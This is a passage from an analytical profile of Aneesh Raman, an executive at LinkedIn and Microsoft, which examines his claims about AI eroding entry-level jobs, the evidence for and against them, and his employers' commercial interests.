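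On 1 October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* that Roslansky was leaving Microsoft altogether. He would advise chief executive Satya Nadella until the end of the year. Roslansky said the next phase of the job would need him at headquarters in Redmond, Washington, every day, but his family's life was in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shapero stayed at LinkedIn. There is no evidence that any of these changes led to Raman's move.

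Raman's role at Microsoft is much less clear. The company doesn't seem to have publicly described his duties or said whom he reports to. The front page of its official blog carried 12 posts between 16 September and 12 November, none of them by or about him (Microsoft, 2026). Some covered related subjects, including one on AI in education and one in which the chief people officer, Amy Coleman, introduced a voluntary exit offer. He may have been publishing elsewhere, most obviously on LinkedIn, and two months is a short time in a new job.

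The best evidence of his work so far is his public appearance in late October at the WIN Summit, run by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. Stoller questioned him there about his "climbing wall", his image for a career that moves sideways and down as well as up. She pointed to research suggesting that women and other disadvantaged groups do better when the criteria for raises and promotions are clear, and asked what would happen to them if careers became less predictable. Raman conceded that losing the familiar rules could be intimidating at first, but thought people would come to climb "in ways that are unique to you". Part of his answer was "radical transparency", meaning making sure workers understand how AI is changing their jobs and what opportunities they have.

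This doesn't fully answer the objection. A woman can know exactly how AI is changing her job and still be unable to tell why a colleague was promoted ahead of her. Figures from Nicole Smith, a Pew Research Center researcher who appeared on a panel with Raman, made the question more pressing. Men's employment had grown by 6.3 percent for each one-point rise in an occupation's AI exposure score, while women's had barely changed. Among workers with no more than a high-school diploma, women's employment had fallen in the more exposed occupations.

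Raman nevertheless predicted that women would gain, because he thinks they are stronger in empathy and judgement and expects employers to value those skills more. He expected more women to become chief executives and women's share of corporate board seats to rise from about a third to half or more. Smith's figures cover employment across whole occupations, so they don't rule out gains at the top, but a more balanced board does little for a woman who loses a clerical job.

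## How did he come to write and speak about AI and work?

In *We Never Left the Industrial Age*, an episode of the Analyse Podcast (Leong, 2026), Raman traced his interest in AI and work to his parents. They came from India in the 1970s because America promised opportunity, and he grew up aware of what they had sacrificed. He found that the harder he worked, the further he got. But in war zones he saw people cleverer than himself trapped in the rubble, and during the financial crisis he saw people go bankrupt and lose their homes. None of them could get as far as their talent and effort should have taken them. At LinkedIn he concluded that the labour market held people back in a similar way, because it rewarded the right degree, employer and connections.

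Raman told this tidy story while promoting a book, but his concern predates the book. His 2016 *Fortune* essay was about people whose circumstances at birth determined how far they could get, and it had nothing to do with AI. AI added the prospect of faster change. Raman told Leong that the earlier effort to put skills at the centre of hiring had been "dogged work, but incremental".

As a writer, Raman was first struck by AI when he realised that GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, could write. This was probably in 2023, judging by what he told Masters of Scale in 2025.

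### Ninety-six percent of an engineer's skills

Raman wrote the first of his two *New York Times* essays on AI with Maria Flynn, president of Jobs for the Future, the non-profit where his earlier co-author Cat Ward worked. In *When Your Technical Skills Are Eclipsed*, published on 14 February 2024, they argued that students had been preparing for the wrong future. The number seeking four-year degrees in computer science and information technology had risen by 41 percent in five years, yet technical skills were among those most exposed to AI. Raman and Flynn thought communication, empathy and critical thinking would last longer. They expected a "relationship economy" to replace the knowledge economy, and wanted colleges and employers to teach people skills as rigorously as technical ones.

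LinkedIn's *Future of Work Report* (2023) estimated that AI could eventually replicate 96 percent of a software engineer's current skills, compared with 76 percent for customer service representatives, 45 percent for teachers and 6 percent for nurses. *Preparing the Workforce for Generative AI* (Kimbrough and Carpanelli, 2023) explains the method. From a catalogue of about 38,000 skills, the researchers picked more than 500 that AI could probably perform. They then counted how many of each occupation's 100 core skills were on that list.

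The method counts skills rather than the hours spent using them. The engineers' exposed skills included Git, TypeScript and Docker, which are all programming tools or languages. An occupation that people describe by listing their tools will therefore score very high, while deciding what to build may count once or not at all, even if it takes up much of the week.

The claim also became stronger over time. LinkedIn originally wrote that AI might "augment" these skills and that software could partly perform the main ones. Raman and Flynn wrote that AI could eventually replicate them. In 2025 Raman told Masters of Scale that AI was disrupting, or would very soon disrupt, 96 percent of the tasks in the job.

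Even the strongest version doesn't mean that 96 percent of engineers will lose their jobs, and Raman never said it did. Suppose ten engineers each spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI cuts this to 10. Each now needs 20 hours for the work that used to take 40. Their company can keep five of them and build the same amount of software, or keep all ten and build twice as much. Its choice will depend mainly on how much more software its customers want, which can't be predicted from the 96 percent figure.

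Raman and Flynn expected engineers to spend the time they saved on collaboration and communication. Kimbrough and Carpanelli expected no occupation to disappear soon, because none consisted entirely of skills that AI could affect. That isn't very reassuring for people in an occupation where AI could affect 96 percent of the skills, and an occupation can lose half its workers without disappearing.

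### The bottom rung

Raman recalled that the first essay "percolated here or there". The second, *I'm a LinkedIn Executive. I See the Bottom Rung of the Career Ladder Breaking*, came out on 19 May 2025 and spread much further. The New Savanna blog post *Under pressure from AI, the bottom rung of the career ladder* (2025) reproduces long extracts.

Raman argued that AI tools were beginning to do the simple tasks that train beginners. Junior developers gain experience by writing simple code and fixing bugs, new lawyers by reviewing documents, and young shop staff by answering customers' questions. Employers now had less reason to give this work to beginners. If they stopped offering it, fewer people would get started, and employers would eventually run short of experienced staff. Raman thought that young people without elite networks or privileged backgrounds would suffer most, because they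 would find it even harder to get in.

He compared the situation to the decline of American manufacturing in the 1980s, when whole communities lost their income and social and political upheaval followed. He wrote that office workers now faced the same kind of disruption. The comparison captures the wider damage well but is misleading about who gets hurt. A factory closure takes jobs from people who already have them, whereas entry-level jobs can disappear without anyone being dismissed. The people affected are those who never get hired, which also makes the damage harder to notice.

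Raman's statistics were weaker than his examples. He wrote that since September 2022, the unemployment rate had risen by 30 percent for college graduates and by about 18 percent for all workers. These are relative increases, and graduates start from a lower rate. A rise of 0.6 percentage points is a 30 percent increase from a rate of 2 percent, but only about 17 percent from a rate of 3.5 percent. The graduate figure, as he gave it, also covers all graduates, not just new ones. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 3,000 senior executives, 63 percent agreed that AI would eventually take on some of their entry-level employees' mundane tasks. An executive could agree with that and still plan to hire as many beginners as before.

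He qualified the argument by mentioning uncertainty over tariffs and trade, and he didn't expect entry-level work to vanish. Ma (2025) added in *AI is ‘breaking’ entry-level jobs that Gen Z workers need* that there was no definitive evidence yet that AI was behind the weak job market.

His remedy was to give beginners harder work. At the accounting firm KPMG, new graduates with AI tools were handling tax assignments that had previously gone to people with at least three years' experience. At the law firm Macfarlanes, junior lawyers were interpreting complex contracts. Raman also wanted colleges to teach the use of AI across all subjects. The two firms show that beginners' jobs can be redesigned this way, but they don't show that a beginner who skips the simple tasks learns to spot a mistake in the complicated ones. Training is also expensive and trained people leave, so each firm would rather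 hire someone another firm has trained. Raman's warning about a future shortage of leaders therefore gives employers as a group a reason to act, but gives any single employer a much weaker one.

### Disagreement at LinkedIn and evidence from hiring

A month later, Dan Shapero, then LinkedIn's chief operating officer, seemed to contradict him. According to the headline of *LinkedIn COO says the bottom rung of Gen Z’s job ladder* (Marioni, 2025), Shapero said that AI isn't breaking the rung. In the article, he was only not ready to declare it broken, "at least not yet", and he acknowledged anecdotal signs that first jobs were getting harder to find. His counterexample was the consulting firm Bain, where he used to make slides and look for research reports in the library. He said technology now does both, but Bain still hires scores of graduates to do other things.

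That is much the same as Raman's remedy, except that Shapero expected firms to adopt it without much prompting. Bain may be too easy a case, since many employers depend less on a steady intake of graduates than a large consulting firm does. Roslansky also sounded "more sanguine" than Raman to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *‘Keep LinkedIn as LinkedIn’*, though he too spoke of a "messy middle" in which people lose jobs before they adapt.

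The best support for Raman's warning comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, an American payroll company, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the other. Employment in the first group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the main cause was less hiring, not more departures, as Raman's argument would predict. But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and they don't claim to know how much of it AI caused. Genre and Parpais found that some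 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but that forecast is about employment in general, not beginners. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explained the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Raman was probably right that beginners were finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations, but the evidence doesn't show that the bottom rung is breaking everywhere, or that AI is the main reason.

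By June 2026 Raman himself was putting more weight on other causes. Asoodani (2026), in *Why young Indians need a ‘today plan’ instead of a 10-year plan*, reports that he also blamed high interest rates and business uncertainty for weak hiring. Interest rates alone don't seem to explain the American gap, which kept widening after they peaked. Raman also said that AI has made applying so easy that recruiters struggle to get through the applications and good candidates find it hard to stand out. This could make a first job harder to get even if AI did none of the work.

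### The climbing wall and the five Cs

When Masters of Scale interviewed him about the second essay, Raman said the career ladder was "done" and that what came next would be better. He expected careers to look more like his own, which he called a climbing wall because he had started over many times and had "gone down to go up". In 2008, for example, he gave up a correspondent's job at CNN and became a campaign intern. He advised young workers to begin with the skills and curiosities they wanted to develop, and to care more about where they worked than what they did there.

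The image of a climbing wall suits someone with an established career. A Harvard graduate with six years at CNN can start again as an intern without much risk to his later prospects, but a beginner still needs a first job, and Raman had just said those were disappearing. He seems to accept that beginners must now start higher up. In Quartz's *The career ladder is collapsing. Gen Z is feeling it first*, he says "entry-level" now means starting in the lobby, not the basement, because employers expect newcomers to arrive fluent in AI.

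To help people find their way, he suggests listing the 12 main tasks in a job and sorting them into three groups:

| Group | What belongs in it | Raman's own work |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Routine tasks that AI can take over | Some first drafts |
| A person with AI | Tasks that AI helps someone do better | Improving a story |
| People | Tasks that depend on human skills | Conversation |

The last group relies on what he calls the five Cs: curiosity, compassion, creativity, communication and courage. He drew up the list with neuroscientists and, according to Fast Company Middle East's *LinkedIn’s chief economic opportunity officer on how to get ahead*, psychologists and behavioural economists. Raman objects to calling these qualities "soft skills" and to the belief that qualities such as creativity are fixed talents. He thinks people can improve all five with daily practice.

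The exercise is useful, but it works best for people with varied jobs. A senior lawyer might put four tasks in each group, but a trainee who mostly reviews documents might put ten in the first, which illustrates the problem of the bottom rung.

It is also unclear how long the last group will stay human. In 2024 Raman and Flynn wrote that technology could amplify people skills "but never replace" them. A year later Raman was more cautious about his own conversations, which he considered safe only until humanoid robots could mimic facial expressions and read an interviewer's cues. AI had already taken over a large part of communication, as he discovered when he saw that GPT could write.

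### "Open to Work"

Raman and Roslansky brought these ideas together in *Open to Work: How to Get Ahead in the Age of AI*, published in 2026. The book draws on LinkedIn data and on case studies of people and companies that adopted AI early. Raman told Gordon (2026), in *Is the org chart dead in the age of AI?*, that he wanted to counter the "fatalism" in discussions of AI and jobs. He also argued that companies should drop the organisation chart, which divides work by department and rank, and let workers try out AI across those boundaries.

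His emphasis had shifted considerably since the second essay. In May 2025 he had warned about graduates' prospects and told employers to redesign their jobs. In 2026 he told Fast Company Middle East that graduates were better placed than the headlines suggested, because they had used AI throughout college and didn't expect to stay with one employer. He worried most about people in his own generation who had never failed or had to adapt. When Gordon asked about workers who just wanted to keep their current duties and a stable wage, Raman replied that "nobody is coming to save any individual but themselves".

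Since 2024, he has consistently held that AI changes the tasks within jobs, that human skills will gain value, and that the outcome depends on what people do. He has declined to predict whether total employment will rise or fall. His warning and his optimism are compatible because a change can hurt beginners now and still improve work later.

The harder problem is that he moved much of the responsibility from employers to workers. If a firm cuts its graduate intake from 100 to 60, a candidate who learns AI and practises the five Cs may well get one of the 60 places, but there are still 40 fewer places. Raman told Leong that people were in "a battle of belief", and that expecting a worse future made one more likely. Confidence can lead someone to learn a new tool or start a business, but it has less influence on how many trainees a company hires.

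Raman is optimistic about AI largely because he has a low opinion of work as it has been. He told Masters of Scale about research by the economist Raj Chetty and others in which children from rich families were about ten times more likely to file patents later in life. Raman believes that billions of people never get to develop their ideas because they lack capital, credentials and connections, and that AI could change this. AI can help someone in a village in India design a product, though she would still need capital.

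### His employers' interests

LinkedIn sells hiring and training services. Its owner, Microsoft, where Raman has reportedly worked since September 2026, sells AI. Both stand to gain if people follow his advice to start using AI immediately and keep learning new skills. LinkedIn's research is sometimes hard to separate from its marketing. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) recommends AI training and internal promotion, and in the same passage advertises LinkedIn Learning and Career Hub, which the company sells for those purposes. Shapero's interview about entry-level jobs also covered Hiring Assistant, a LinkedIn product that automates much of a recruiter's routine work.

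Raman and Flynn disclosed Microsoft's investment in AI in their 2024 essay. This conflict of interest counts against some of Raman's claims more than others. A company that sells AI gains little by warning that AI is shutting young people out of work, so the bottom-rung essay is, if anything, more credible for coming from LinkedIn. His assurances that AI will change jobs without ending work, and that workers will have more control than ever, deserve more suspicion because they are what his employers would like customers to believe.

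Bob Safian, the Masters of Scale interviewer, asked him whether companies that benefit from technology have any obligation to those it leaves behind, and said he had heard more lip service than investment. Raman said yes, but set the obligation aside because some executives would say their job was to grow and make profits. He mainly argued that looking after employees is also the best way to grow, because AI will let every company build technology, so only talented people will set one apart. That argument gives a company a reason to treat its existing staff well, but little reason to hire a 22-year-old it doesn't yet need. Raman wanted business, government and universities to discuss entry-level workers, and said technology companies should "obviously" take part, but he didn't say what they should pay for or promise.

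In the same interview he limited himself to AI at work. He called cybersecurity, disinformation and the effect of AI on social cohesion "real debates we have to have", and left them to others.
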